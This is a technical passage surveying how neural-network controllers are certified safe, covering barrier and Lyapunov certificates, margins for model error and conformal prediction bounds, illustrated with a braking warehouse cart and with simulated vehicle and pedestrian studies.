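Li and colleagues note two practical drawbacks of counterexample-guided training. It often needs a specially designed starting network, and the final network may be hard to verify. Certified training addresses the second drawback by including the verifier's bounds in the training loss. It adjusts the network to push negative lower bounds above zero and splits the boxes where the bounds stay negative, as in branch and bound. For a quadrotor moving in a plane, this produced a model five times faster to verify than one from counterexample-guided training.

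The same loop can also train the controller. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) start with a controller trained by reinforcement learning or imitation, then use counterexamples to fine-tune it together with its Lyapunov and barrier functions. A single certificate over all the states would be too large for the groups of robots and columns of vehicles they study, so each agent has its own functions. Its barrier function depends only on the agent and a limited number of neighbours. A certificate for a small group can then be reused for a larger one with the same local structure.

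### Exact checks and set-based training

A verifier can check some neural barrier functions exactly. A ReLU network is linear wherever the same neurons are active, so the boundary *h* = 0 consists of flat pieces that meet at hinges. *SEEV* (2024) lists the activation regions along this boundary and checks that the set inside it contains no unsafe states. It then checks the barrier condition on each flat piece. The hinges need a separate check because *h* has no single gradient there. When a check fails, the method returns a counterexample and the type of failure for use in further training. However, the number of pieces can grow quickly with the size of the network.

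*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) merges training and verification into one procedure. Its function *B* has the opposite sign to *h*. *B* must be positive on all unsafe states, zero or negative on all starting states, and strictly decreasing along the system's motion wherever *B* = 0. The program passes whole sets of states through the network and adds a penalty to the loss for each condition that the resulting bounds do not yet prove. To find the states where *B* = 0, it splits the state space and discards the pieces that provably contain none. A loss of zero proves the certificate without a further check.

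They tested this on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, ran each one with ten random initialisations, and succeeded every time. The table compares some of the average times with those of FOSSIL, a tool that uses the counterexample loop. Both ran on laptops, but FOSSIL's was more powerful.

| System | State variables | Range of each variable | Linear layers in *B* | Set-based training | FOSSIL |
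|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo, linear | 8 | −2.2 to 2.2 | 1 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s, 80% success |
| Peruffo, linear | 6 | −2.2 to 2.2 | 1 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s, 70% success |
| Ratschan, with sines | 9 | −0.3 to 0.3 | 1 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s |
| Darboux, polynomial | 2 | −2 to 2 | 2 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s, 90% success |
| Lyapunov, polynomial | 3 | −2 to 2 | 2 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Exponential | 2 | −2 to 2 | 3 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s |

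Set-based training was faster on nine of the 13 systems, but its results in high dimensions are less impressive than they look, because *B* was a single linear layer for every system with four or more variables. The boundary between safe and unsafe was therefore one flat surface. The slowest system had only two variables but needed the deepest network. Unneeded layers can also make runs slower and less likely to succeed. On a linear system with four variables, a single layer succeeded in every run in about a second, while three layers succeeded in 30 to 50 per cent of runs and took 99 to 440 seconds on average.

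The guarantee also holds without a time limit only if the system stays within the given ranges. The conditions on *B* cover only those states, and the theorem assumes the system never leaves them. In the nine-variable system, the first variable rises at a rate of about 1 and its range ends at 0.3, so every trajectory leaves the box within about 0.6 units of time. The certificate does not cover what happens afterwards. If a verifier can prove the clause that keeps the next state in the box, or its continuous counterpart, this assumption is no longer needed.

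### A margin for model error

Kranzlmüller and colleagues work with known equations. A designer who has only a learned model f̂ can check the barrier condition for f̂, but the true system moves at the rate f̂ + e, where *e* is the model error. The remedy is to demand more of the model than the plain condition does. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call *h* a robust barrier function with margin *r* if at every state some permitted action *u* satisfies

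∇h(x) · f̂(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖·r.

The double bars denote the length of a vector. With r = 0, this is the plain condition for the model.

To see why the margin is enough, split the true rate of change of *h* into two parts:

ḣ = ∇h · f̂ + ∇h · e.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never below minus the product of their lengths, so ∇h · e ≥ −‖∇h‖·‖e‖. The worst case is an error that points in exactly the direction in which *h* falls fastest. Combining this with the robust condition gives

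ḣ ≥ −γh + ‖∇h‖·r − ‖∇h‖·‖e‖ = −γh + ‖∇h‖·(r − ‖e‖).

If the error is at most *r*, the last term is not negative, so the true system satisfies the plain barrier condition, ḣ ≥ −γh, and the earlier proof applies unchanged.

This argument uses the error only at the states and actions that occur, so it is enough for the error to stay below *r* along the trajectory, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out. The model can be badly wrong about a cart at ten metres per second if the cart never goes that fast.

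The margin also doesn't have to grow with the horizon, as it does for a long prediction. A controller that enforces the barrier condition starts from a fresh measurement each time, so *r* only has to cover the error at that moment.

Many learned models predict the next state instead of a rate of change. For these, the condition becomes

h(f̂(x, u)) − L·r ≥ (1 − γ)h(x),

where γ is at most 1 and *L* is now the Lipschitz constant of *h* instead of the model's. An error of size *r* can lower *h* by at most L·r, so after *k* steps *h* is still at least (1 − γ)^k times its starting value. This covers the moments at which the controller acts, and a separate argument has to cover the time between them. The continuous version has the opposite weakness, since it assumes a controller that reacts at every instant.

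Lyapunov functions can tolerate errors too, but a system under constant disturbance generally cannot settle exactly at its target. Li and colleagues therefore give a weaker guarantee. If a disturbance can add at most ν to *V* in one step, and ν is no larger than κρ, then *V* stays at or below ρ. With κ at 0.1 and ρ at 4, for example, ν can be at most 0.4, so *V* is at most 0.9 × 4 + 0.4 = 4 after the next step. The guarantee again requires the next state to stay in the box.

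### When the brakes are too weak

The robust condition is useful only if some permitted action satisfies it, and real actuators have limits. If the dynamics depend linearly on the action, the best action lies at a corner of the permitted set. Li and colleagues use this so that a verifier can prove a suitable action exists at every state by checking only the corners. For the cart, the corners are no braking and full braking.

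Suppose now that the floor may be wet, which can reduce the deceleration by up to 0.7 m/s². The earlier barrier function fails. At h = 0, full braking just keeps *h* from falling on a dry floor and leaves nothing for a margin. The designers have to use the stopping distance for 1.8 m/s² instead, so that

h = d − 0.1 − v²/3.6.

At 2 m/s, the cart must now be at least 1.2 metres from the wall, where 0.9 metres was enough before.

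Even this function fails the general condition, because ‖∇h‖·r allows for an error in any direction. With *r* at 0.7, that includes an error of 0.7 m/s in how fast the distance shrinks, which would let a stationary cart move into the wall in a way no brake could prevent. A wet floor affects only the deceleration, so the designers can apply the margin to that direction alone and replace ‖∇h‖·r with 0.7v/1.8. Full braking at h = 0 provides exactly this much, so knowing where a model can be wrong may decide whether a certificate exists.

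The problem is harder when *r* comes from data, because nobody knows its value in advance. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) requires a suitable action at every state for every value of *r* that the data could produce. If the brakes have limited strength, such an action may not always exist.

### Measuring the state and knowing the margin

The controller must also know the state to evaluate *h*. If the cart's sensor always overstates the distance to the wall by five centimetres, the cart may come five centimetres closer than planned, which is within the ten centimetres of clearance. A fluctuating error is harder to handle because it also changes how quickly *h* appears to fall. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume that the data they use to compute their margin are noise-free, and they refer to a separate method for noisy measurements.

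Some systems can only estimate their state from camera images or other partial readings. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) notes that most earlier neural Lyapunov work avoided this case because the methods did not scale well enough. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) handles it by adding a second network that estimates the state. The verifier treats the estimation error as extra inputs and must prove the condition for every combination of true state and error in the box. If each state variable has its own estimation error, the number of dimensions doubles.

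The value of *r* sometimes comes from physical knowledge, such as a lower limit on the grip of any floor in the warehouse. A neural network fitted to data usually has no such known limit, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues warn that estimates from data are often heuristic and too low. For instance, the largest error in a test set is only a lower bound on the largest possible error.

*Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) applies a robust barrier condition to robot arms. Its method keeps the arm in its safe set with certainty if engineers know in advance how fast the disturbance can change. If they estimate that rate by conformal prediction, the arm stays there only with a stated probability, and only if the recent data are exchangeable. The time limit can also return. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues estimate *r* from runs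 of a fixed length, so their guarantee lasts only as long as one such run.

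## Conformal prediction: an error bound from held-out runs

Verifiers and barrier functions both need a limit on the model's error, but neither can provide one. Conformal prediction uses held-out runs to calculate a weaker limit, which the error on the next run will stay below with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. It treats the model as a black box, so the calculation is the same for a one-line formula and a large world model.

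Most work on robots uses split conformal prediction, which keeps training data separate from calibration data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces this version to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

### The procedure

1. Train the model and then fix it.
2. Choose a score, a single number that measures how wrong the model was in a run. For the cart, this can be the largest gap between the predicted and the true distance at any of the 20 time steps.
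3. Collect *n* runs that played no part in training, the calibration set, and compute the score of each.
4. Choose the probability α with which the bound may fail. Sort the scores and take the *k*-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Use that score, *q*, as the bound for the next run.

Suppose the designers record 99 runs of the cart and choose α = 0.05. Then k = 0.95 × 100 = 95. If the 95th smallest score is 30 centimetres, then with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the prediction in the next run will be off by at most 30 centimetres at every step. These runs would not support the supplier's second claim, a bound of 20 centimetres at the same probability.

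The calibration runs need a reliable record of what happened, and the designers have to include runs in which the predictor fails. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which predicts how objects around a robot will move, gives a run an infinite score if a required prediction is missing or invalid. With 99 runs and k = 95, the bound is finite with up to four such runs and infinite with five or more. Leaving them out would make the bound look better, but the bound would then apply only to runs in which the predictor works.

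### Why the bound holds for the next run

The proof uses the rank of the next run's score, Sₙ₊₁, among the calibration scores S₁, …, Sₙ. The bound fails if Sₙ₊₁ is larger than the *k*-th smallest calibration score, which means that at least *k* of the calibration scores are strictly smaller than Sₙ₊₁.

Now put all n + 1 scores in one sorted list. The first *k* entries each have at most k − 1 scores strictly below them, so at most n + 1 − k runs can have *k* or more below them. If each run is equally likely to hold any place in the list, the next run is one of these with a probability of at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). Therefore

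P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

For the cart, at most five of the 100 runs can have 95 or more smaller scores, and the next run has at most a 5 per cent chance of being one of them.

If no two scores are equal, the probability is exactly k/(n + 1), so the bound is barely looser than necessary. The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the next run's place in the list. With 100 calibration runs, the 95th smallest score would give only 95/101, or 94.1 per cent, so the formula uses the 96th. The probability is averaged over the random draw of the calibration runs as well as the next run, so the bound from one particular set of 99 may cover somewhat more or less than 95 per cent of future runs.

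The proof's only assumption, used in the step about equal chances, is that the scores are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent runs drawn from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are runs drawn at random without replacement from a fixed log.

Exchangeable runs may still depend on each other. Suppose all 100 runs take place on the same day, and that day's humidity makes every error larger or smaller. The errors are dependent, but every ordering of them is equally likely, so the proof still holds. The proof fails if the first 99 runs use new brake pads and the last one uses worn pads. A planner that picks its commands by searching the model can also make the next run unlike the recorded ones.

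Exchangeability is also why the model is fixed first. A network usually fits its training runs better than new ones, so scores from training runs would be too small, and the next run's score would tend to rank near the top. The same problem arises, less obviously, if the designers train ten models and keep the one with the smallest calibration errors. But they can score the old runs again with a new model, as long as nobody used those runs to train or select it.

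Full conformal prediction needs no separate calibration set. It includes the next case in the training data, so that training treats every case the same way. Since that case's outcome is unknown, the method has to retrain the model for every possible outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this makes better use of the data but takes far more computation, which rules it out for most neural networks.

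### What a bad model costs

The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the model or the shape of the error distribution. *Lies We Can Trust* (2025), which bounds the uncertainty in where a robot's actions will take it, states that the guarantee holds for any fixed model, whether written by hand or trained. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) relies on this to bound the gap between a nominal model's trajectories and those of the true system, whose equations are unknown.

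An inaccurate model gets a wide bound. For example, a model might predict that the cart will stay where it is. If the cart is moving at 2 m/s with little braking, that prediction is off by almost four metres after two seconds. If many runs are like that, the 95th smallest score might be 3.5 metres. That bound would be valid but useless for a cart that starts between one and five metres from the wall. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the bound can even be infinite.

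The width also depends on the score, which the designers can choose to match the harm. Nobody gets hurt if the cart stops earlier than predicted, so the score can count only how much the model overestimates the distance to the wall. The resulting bound is never wider than the two-sided one. The proof stays the same because it only compares one number per run.

### One score for the whole run

The cart's 99 runs contain 99 × 20 = 1,980 errors, one per time step. These errors can't serve as a calibration set of 1,980 because they are not exchangeable. Swapping steps between runs would change their joint distribution. On a wet floor the prediction is off at most steps of the run, so errors from the same run tend to be large together. Errors also grow along a run, so the twentieth is usually larger than the first.

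Even a correct bound for single steps would not guarantee that a whole run stays within it. Suppose the model's error exceeds the bound at exactly one of the 20 steps in every run. The bound then holds for 95 per cent of all steps but fails in every run, and one bad step may be enough to hit the wall. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) scores individual transitions, so its guarantee applies to a single transition.

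Using the largest error in each run as its score avoids both difficulties. The 99 runs give 99 scores, which are exchangeable if the runs are. If the largest error in the next run is at most *q*, so is the error at every step, so one probability covers the whole run.

The older alternative computes a separate bound for each step and combines them with a union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the individual chances. To keep the total at 5 per cent over 20 steps, each step's bound can have only a 0.25 per cent chance of failing. This method is valid even though the steps depend on each other, but that dependence makes the bounds looser than necessary. A run that breaks the bound at step 19 will often break it at step 20 too, and the sum counts both failures.

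Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, measured the difference on simulated pedestrians. They predicted positions over 20 steps (2.5 seconds) with a recurrent network and calibrated on 596 trajectories with a target of 95 per cent. Over 500 repetitions, the union bound covered 99.4 per cent of new trajectories on average, while two versions of the single score covered 94.6 per cent, slightly below the target. The formula for *k* explains the gap. At 0.25 per cent per step, *k* is 596, so the union bound used the largest calibration error at each step, while the single score used the 568th smallest score.

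### Weights for early and late steps

The plain maximum has a drawback too, since it gives a loose bound for the early steps. Errors tend to be largest at the end of a run, so the last steps determine the score, but the resulting bound applies to every step. For the cart, it would allow an error of 30 centimetres after a tenth of a second, when the model is rarely off by more than one centimetre.

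*Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) therefore gives each step a weight. If eₜ is the error at step *t* and aₜ > 0 its weight, the score is

S = max over *t* of aₜ·eₜ,

and the bound at step *t* is q/aₜ. Suppose the largest error in a separate set of runs was 1 centimetre at the first step and 25 centimetres at the last. The designers can use the inverses of these figures as weights, so that every error becomes a fraction of the largest one seen at its step. If the calibration runs then give q = 1.2, the bound is 1.2 centimetres at the first step and 30 centimetres at the last. It still holds at all steps together with a probability of 95 per cent.

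The weights must not come from the calibration runs, for the same reason as the model. The 2023 paper optimises them to make the bounds as tight as possible on a separate set of runs. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses the same approach for learned dynamics models. The pedestrian experiment set aside 50 trajectories for the weights. The optimised weights gave smaller regions than the simple inverses but took 83 milliseconds to compute instead of 0.16. Lindemann and colleagues warn that this time may grow drastically with longer horizons or more trajectories.

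In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) apply the simple kind of weights to a world model that predicts a parking vehicle's motion from overhead images. For a car, each prediction covers 32 steps of 0.2 seconds, with three coordinates per step (two for position and one for heading). The researchers divide each error by the largest training-data error for the same step and coordinate, which makes metres and degrees comparable. The score is the largest of the 96 results.

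They used one prediction from each of 1,000 held-out trajectories and set α to 0.05, so *q* is the 951st smallest score. A union bound over the same 96 errors would have needed at least 1,919 trajectories to give any finite bound.

### Scores scaled by a learned uncertainty

Weights can differ between early and late steps, but they are the same for a wet floor and a dry floor. To account for this difference, the designers can train a second network, σ̂ ("sigma-hat"), that estimates the size of the error from the situation at the start of a run. The score is then the largest error in the run divided by σ̂, and the bound for a new run that starts in situation *x* is q·σ̂(x).

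If a camera shows the floor, σ̂ might be 2 centimetres for dry concrete and 25 centimetres for a wet patch. With q = 1.5, the bound is 3 centimetres on the concrete and 37.5 centimetres on the wet patch, so the cart can drive closer to the wall when the floor is dry. A single bound for both would be too cautious on the dry floor or too narrow on the wet one.

The second network, like the first, doesn't have to be accurate. If it is overconfident by a factor of two everywhere, the calibration scores double, *q* doubles, and the bound stays the same. Overconfidence only on wet floors is a bigger problem, because the same *q* applies to all runs. The 95 per cent still holds over wet and dry runs together, but most of the failures may happen on the wet ones.

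### How many runs a small probability needs

The formula for *k* sets a limit on how small α can be. The *k*-th smallest of *n* scores exists only if *k* is at most *n*, and since *n* is a whole number, this means

(1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, or α ≥ 1/(n + 1).

With n held-out runs, the procedure returns an infinite bound if the failure probability α is smaller than 1/(n + 1). The designers therefore need at least 19 runs for a failure probability of 5 per cent, and at least 999,999 for one in a million. The table compares this with a union bound over 20 steps, which divides α by 20.

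| Probability that the bound fails | Fewest runs, one score per run | Fewest runs, union bound over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 19 | 399 |
| 1 per cent | 99 | 1,999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 19,999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 19,999,999 |

At one run a minute, around the clock, 999,999 runs take almost two years. With the smallest possible set, *q* is the largest score, so a single unusual run or faulty sensor reading can determine the bound. With twice as many runs, the designers could use the second-largest score instead.

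Catastrophic failures are usually rare, and a bound at 95 per cent places no limit on the errors in the other 5 per cent. Suppose the calibration scores come from the earlier example of 1,000 runs, where 990 dry runs have an error of one centimetre and ten wet runs have an error of 40 centimetres. For α = 0.05, the bound is the 951st smallest score, which is one centimetre. This bound is correct, but every collision happens in the wet runs, whose errors exceed it. For α = 0.01, the bound is the 991st smallest score, which is 40 centimetres.

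The wet runs appear in this data, but a rare failure may not. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, a set of 99 runs has a 91 per cent chance of containing none. In that case, no calculation on the 99 scores alone can distinguish this cart from one that never fails, so a method that assumes nothing about the distribution needs more runs.

Stronger assumptions can reduce the number of runs needed. Lindemann and colleagues mention extreme value theory, which estimates extreme outcomes from the largest observed ones, but it needs assumptions about how the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A million simulated runs may be feasible, but the guarantee then applies to the next simulated run. It carries over to the real cart only if real runs are exchangeable with the simulated ones.

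Another option is to calibrate on the failures themselves. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) show a person many runs of a robot, possibly in simulation, and the person stops any run that looks unsafe. From each stopped run, the method records only the state in which it was stopped. It then marks out a region around these states and raises an alarm when the robot enters it. Full conformal prediction sets the size of the region. Because the score is the distance to the nearest recorded failure, the method needs no retraining and can use every recorded failure.

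The guarantee is that the alarm misses at most a chosen share of future unsafe runs. Only failures count towards *n*, so 19 of them are enough for a miss rate of at most 5 per cent. If the robot fails once in 1,000 runs, collecting 19 failures takes about 19,000 runs. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms or how often the robot fails.

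## What the stated probability is averaged over

With 99 calibration runs, the conformal bound for the cart is the 95th smallest score, and it holds for the next run with probability at least 95 per cent. This guarantee is easy to confuse with several different claims that sound similar.

| Kind of claim | What it means for the cart | Does the basic method establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal coverage | If many teams each record 99 runs, compute a bound and try it on one new run, it holds for at least 95 per cent of them on average | Yes |
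| Calibration-conditional coverage | The bound from these particular 99 runs will hold in at least 95 per cent of future runs | Only with a stricter rank, and then with a stated confidence |
| State-conditional coverage | The bound holds with 95 per cent probability from one given starting state, such as two metres from the wall on a wet patch | No |
| Failure-rate bound | The cart hits the wall in at most 5 per cent of runs | No, this needs a count of collisions |

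Some papers state which kind of probability they use. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, for example, notes that all its probabilities are marginal.

### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The cart's designers calibrate once and may then use the same bound for months, so what matters to them is the set they actually drew. Call a run bad if its error is among the largest 5 per cent that the cart produces in the long run. The bound covers less than 95 per cent of future runs exactly when the 95th smallest score falls short of the bad runs' errors, which happens when at most four of the 99 calibration runs were bad. On average 4.95 of them are bad, so this is common. If the runs are independent and the scores continuous, its probability is

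Σ C(99, i) · 0.05^i · 0.95^(99−i), summed over i from 0 to 4,

where C(99, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of 99. The sum is 0.44. In other words, about 44 per cent of calibration sets give a bound that covers less than 95 per cent of future runs.

The same argument works for any level of coverage. The coverage that a randomly drawn set gives follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution, or in general Beta(k, n + 1 − k) for the *k*-th smallest of *n* scores. The mean of Beta(95, 5) is 95 per cent, which is the marginal guarantee, but about 2.5 per cent of sets give coverage below 90 per cent.

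More data makes the shortfalls smaller but not rarer. With 999 runs and the 950th smallest score, about 48 per cent of sets still fall below 95 per cent coverage, but only about 0.4 per cent fall below 93 per cent, compared with 17 per cent of sets with 99 runs.

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, demonstrated the problem for conformal risk control, a variant that limits an average loss instead of the chance of a miss. They simulated a loss between 0 and 1 and could calculate its true average, the risk, exactly for every setting of the method. In each of 10,000 trials, the method used ten calibration cases to select a setting meant to keep the risk at or below 0.4. The mean risk over all trials was 0.336, so the marginal guarantee held, but in 20.92 per cent of the trials the selected setting had a risk above 0.4.

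The share of trials that exceeded the target was even higher, 43.76 per cent, with 1,000 calibration images and a method that labels the objects in a picture. The paper's own rule, designed to exceed the target in at most 5 per cent of trials, exceeded it in 5.11 per cent. Its lists of labels were only slightly longer, at 3.04 labels per image instead of 2.93. On the simulated loss, with only ten cases, the same rule was very cautious, exceeding the target in 0.11 per cent of trials with a mean risk of 0.176.

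### A stricter rank

The designers can protect themselves against an unlucky set by using a higher-ranked score. They choose a confidence 1 − β and take the smallest *k* for which

Σ C(n, i) · α^i · (1 − α)^(n−i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to n − k.

This is the earlier sum with the number of bad runs reduced until an unlucky set is rare enough. For 99 runs and α = 0.05, it gives these figures:

| Score used as the bound | Sets with coverage below 95 per cent | Sets with coverage below 90 per cent |
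|---|---|---|
| 95th smallest | 44% | 2.5% |
| 96th | 26% | 0.8% |
| 97th | 12% | 0.2% |
| 98th | 3.9% | 0.04% |
| 99th (the largest) | 0.6% | 0.003% |

Using the 98th score, the designers can state with 96 per cent confidence that the bound covers at least 95 per cent of future runs. The 96 per cent is the probability that a random set of calibration runs gives a bound with at least that coverage. If both figures are set at 95 per cent, a finite bound of this kind requires at least 59 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the marginal guarantee.

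This correction assumes independent runs, while the marginal guarantee requires only exchangeable runs. If one day's humidity makes all 99 calibration errors smaller, the bound may be too small for most other days, and the correction does not account for that.

Many papers use a simpler correction based on Hoeffding's inequality, which raises the level 1 − α by √(ln(1/β)/(2n)). It is valid but loose. With 1 − α and 1 − β both set to 95 per cent, it needs more than 600 runs to give a finite bound.

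Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested the Hoeffding correction in a simulation of one car following another. The controller uses 10,000 samples of the lead car's acceleration to bound how hard that car may brake. The following car had to stay safe over the next ten steps at least 80 per cent of the time, for at least 85 per cent of calibration sets. Over 10,000 trials, each with its own calibration set, the marginal bound reached the 80 per cent level in only 52.23 per cent of trials, while the corrected bound reached it in 99.97 per cent.

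The corrected bound was more cautious than the marginal one. It allowed for braking at 2.10 m/s² on average, up from 1.56 m/s², while the hardest braking in the simulation was 8 m/s². Most of the increase comes from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality. For the distribution that Lee and colleagues simulated, the exact formula would give the same guarantee with a bound of about 1.64 m/s². They drew a new, independent acceleration every hundredth of a second, and they point out that their guarantee does not cover accelerations that depend on one another, as those in real braking do.

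If a system needs several bounds, the combined guarantee adds up their miscoverage rates (one minus coverage) and, separately, their failure probabilities (one minus confidence). Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, proves this for any number of bounds, whether or not their errors are independent. For example, if one bound covers a vehicle's position and another its heading, each with 97.5 per cent coverage at 97.5 per cent confidence, then both hold together in at least 95 per cent of runs, with at least 95 per cent confidence.

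### A given starting state

A bound that covers 95 per cent of all future runs can still fail on every run in a group that makes up at most 5 per cent of the total, such as runs from a particular starting state. The earlier one-centimetre bound failed on every wet-floor run.

Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the stated probability for every individual starting state with a finite error bound. The calibration runs will almost never include one that started from exactly the state in question, so the data cannot rule out an arbitrarily large error there.

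The designers can get coverage for a few broad groups, such as types of floor, by calibrating each group separately, but each group then needs enough runs of its own. With ten wet runs, the bound is finite only for coverage up to 10/11, or about 91 per cent. For 95 per cent the designers need 19 wet runs, which means recording about 1,900 runs if one in a hundred is wet.

People often overlook that conformal coverage is an average over cases and may not hold for each one. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) begins its list of misconceptions with the idea that the method gives individualised uncertainty, which a doctor would want for the patient at hand. A similar gap appears in control. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* proves a safety theorem by assuming that coverage holds for every fixed initial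 state. The theorem follows from that assumption, but calibrating on randomly drawn initial states establishes coverage only on average over those states.

### Counting failures

These kinds of coverage all concern prediction error, so none of them bounds how often the cart crashes. The designers can bound the crash rate directly by running the cart with its final controller and counting the collisions.

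The standard way to turn such a count into a guarantee is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the largest failure rate that could still plausibly produce so few failures. If *m* of *n* independent runs fail, the upper bound *p* with confidence 1 − β solves

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i) = β, summed over i from 0 to m.

With no failures in 99 runs, this reduces to (1 − p)^99 = 0.05, so *p* is about 3.0 per cent. A cart that crashes more often than that has less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 99 runs without a crash. One failure raises the bound to 4.7 per cent, and two raise it to 6.2 per cent.

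The bound does not use a learned model, and it applies to the closed loop. But it also averages over starting states and floors, weighted by how often they occur in the test. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) computes such bounds from simulated runs. It assumes that the simulator reproduces the real system's random behaviour exactly, and it also calculates how much confidence is lost when the simulator does not.

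Vincent and colleagues add that choosing the best of several controllers requires a correction, because the best result may be due to luck. For example, in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) trained five safety filters for a simulated car that overtakes in traffic and tested each in 50 runs. Without a filter, 46 per cent of runs ended in a collision or off the road. With the best filter, one run did, or 2 per cent. For a single filter chosen in advance, one failure in 50 gives an upper bound of 9.1 per cent on the failure probability, at 95 per cent confidence. To keep that confidence after choosing among five filters, each bound must hold with 99 per cent confidence, which raises the best filter's bound to 12.6 per cent.

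### Coppola and Mazo's objection

The formula for the stricter rank and the Clopper-Pearson formula contain the same sum, and several papers have used conformal prediction to derive failure rates. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that this is a mistake. ("Training-conditional" is another name for calibration-conditional.) They fault three works:

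- Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, check regions of states that a neural network has labelled safe. In a problem with three vehicles, 731 of 3,684,118 simulated starts from such a region led to a collision. They concluded with 90 per cent confidence that at least 99.979 per cent of the region is safe.
- Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, rely on the same framework.
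- Vincent and colleagues derive their bounds with tools from conformal prediction and describe the one for failures as analogous to Clopper-Pearson.

The objection is based on an example with two calibration runs. The score is 1 if the cart crashes and 0 otherwise. For 2/3 ≤ α < 1, the rule for *k* selects the smaller of the two scores. If at least one run was safe, the bound is 0, which amounts to predicting that the next run will be safe. If both crashed, the bound is 1, which is always correct but useless because it allows either outcome.

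Let *b* be the true crash rate, and suppose the designers want the prediction to be right with a probability of at least 1 − E. The theorem behind calibration-conditional coverage guarantees this for at least a share E² of calibration sets. If E is 0.5, that share is 25 per cent. If *b* is 0.6, the prediction "safe" is right only 40 per cent of the time, which is below the 50 per cent target. The target is met only if both calibration runs crash, which has a probability of 0.6², or 36 per cent, so the theorem holds only because of the useless predictions.

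Now suppose that one run crashes and the other is safe. The prediction is "safe". The crash rate is 60 per cent, so concluding with 25 per cent confidence that it is at most 50 per cent would be wrong every time the prediction is "safe". Coppola and Mazo infer that the theorem describes how often a set of predicted outcomes is large enough and does not estimate *b*. They recommend the traditional binomial bounds.

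The example supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. A Clopper-Pearson bound is also either right or wrong once the data are in, and its confidence describes how often the procedure gives a true bound over many repetitions. Suppose a procedure reports "the crash rate is at most E" whenever the prediction is "safe", and otherwise reports nothing. If *b* is at most E, the report is never false. If *b* is larger, it is false with probability 1 − b², which is less than 1 − E². The procedure therefore avoids error with probability at least E², as the theorem states.

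With more runs, the same reasoning gives a useful test. Suppose the designers decide in advance to certify a crash rate of at most 5 per cent if no more than one of 99 runs crashes. A cart whose true crash rate is above 5 per cent then has at most a 3.9 per cent chance of passing.

The conformal theorem requires α to be fixed before anyone sees the calibration data. Lin and Bansal instead set it to (*m* + 1)/(*N* + 1), where *m* is the number of failures they observed in *N* simulations, so their conformal derivation is invalid. However, their formula is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, which is designed for an observed count, so their figure of 99.979 per cent is correct on binomial grounds. The failure bound of Vincent and colleagues should hold for the same reason, if it matches Clopper-Pearson as they describe.

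The two methods share a formula because both relate a threshold to the number of runs that exceed it. Conformal calibration fixes the number of exceptions and calculates the threshold from the data, while a failure-rate bound fixes the threshold, such as contact with the wall, and counts the exceptions. The binomial method suits the supplier's claim that predictions stay within 20 centimetres in 95 per cent of runs, because the claim fixes the threshold. A test of 99 runs supports the claim with 95 per cent confidence only if at most one run exceeds 20 centimetres.

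### Whether scenario optimisation rescues the conformal derivation

Lin and Bansal also justify their result using scenario optimisation. This method from control engineering finds the best decision that satisfies a constraint in all sampled cases, or in all but *r* of them, and then bounds the probability that a new case violates the constraint. In calibration, the decision is the bound *q*, and the constraint is that a run's score not exceed *q*. The smallest *q* that meets this constraint in all but *r* of *n* runs is the (n − r)-th smallest score. With 99 runs and four exceptions, that is again the 95th.

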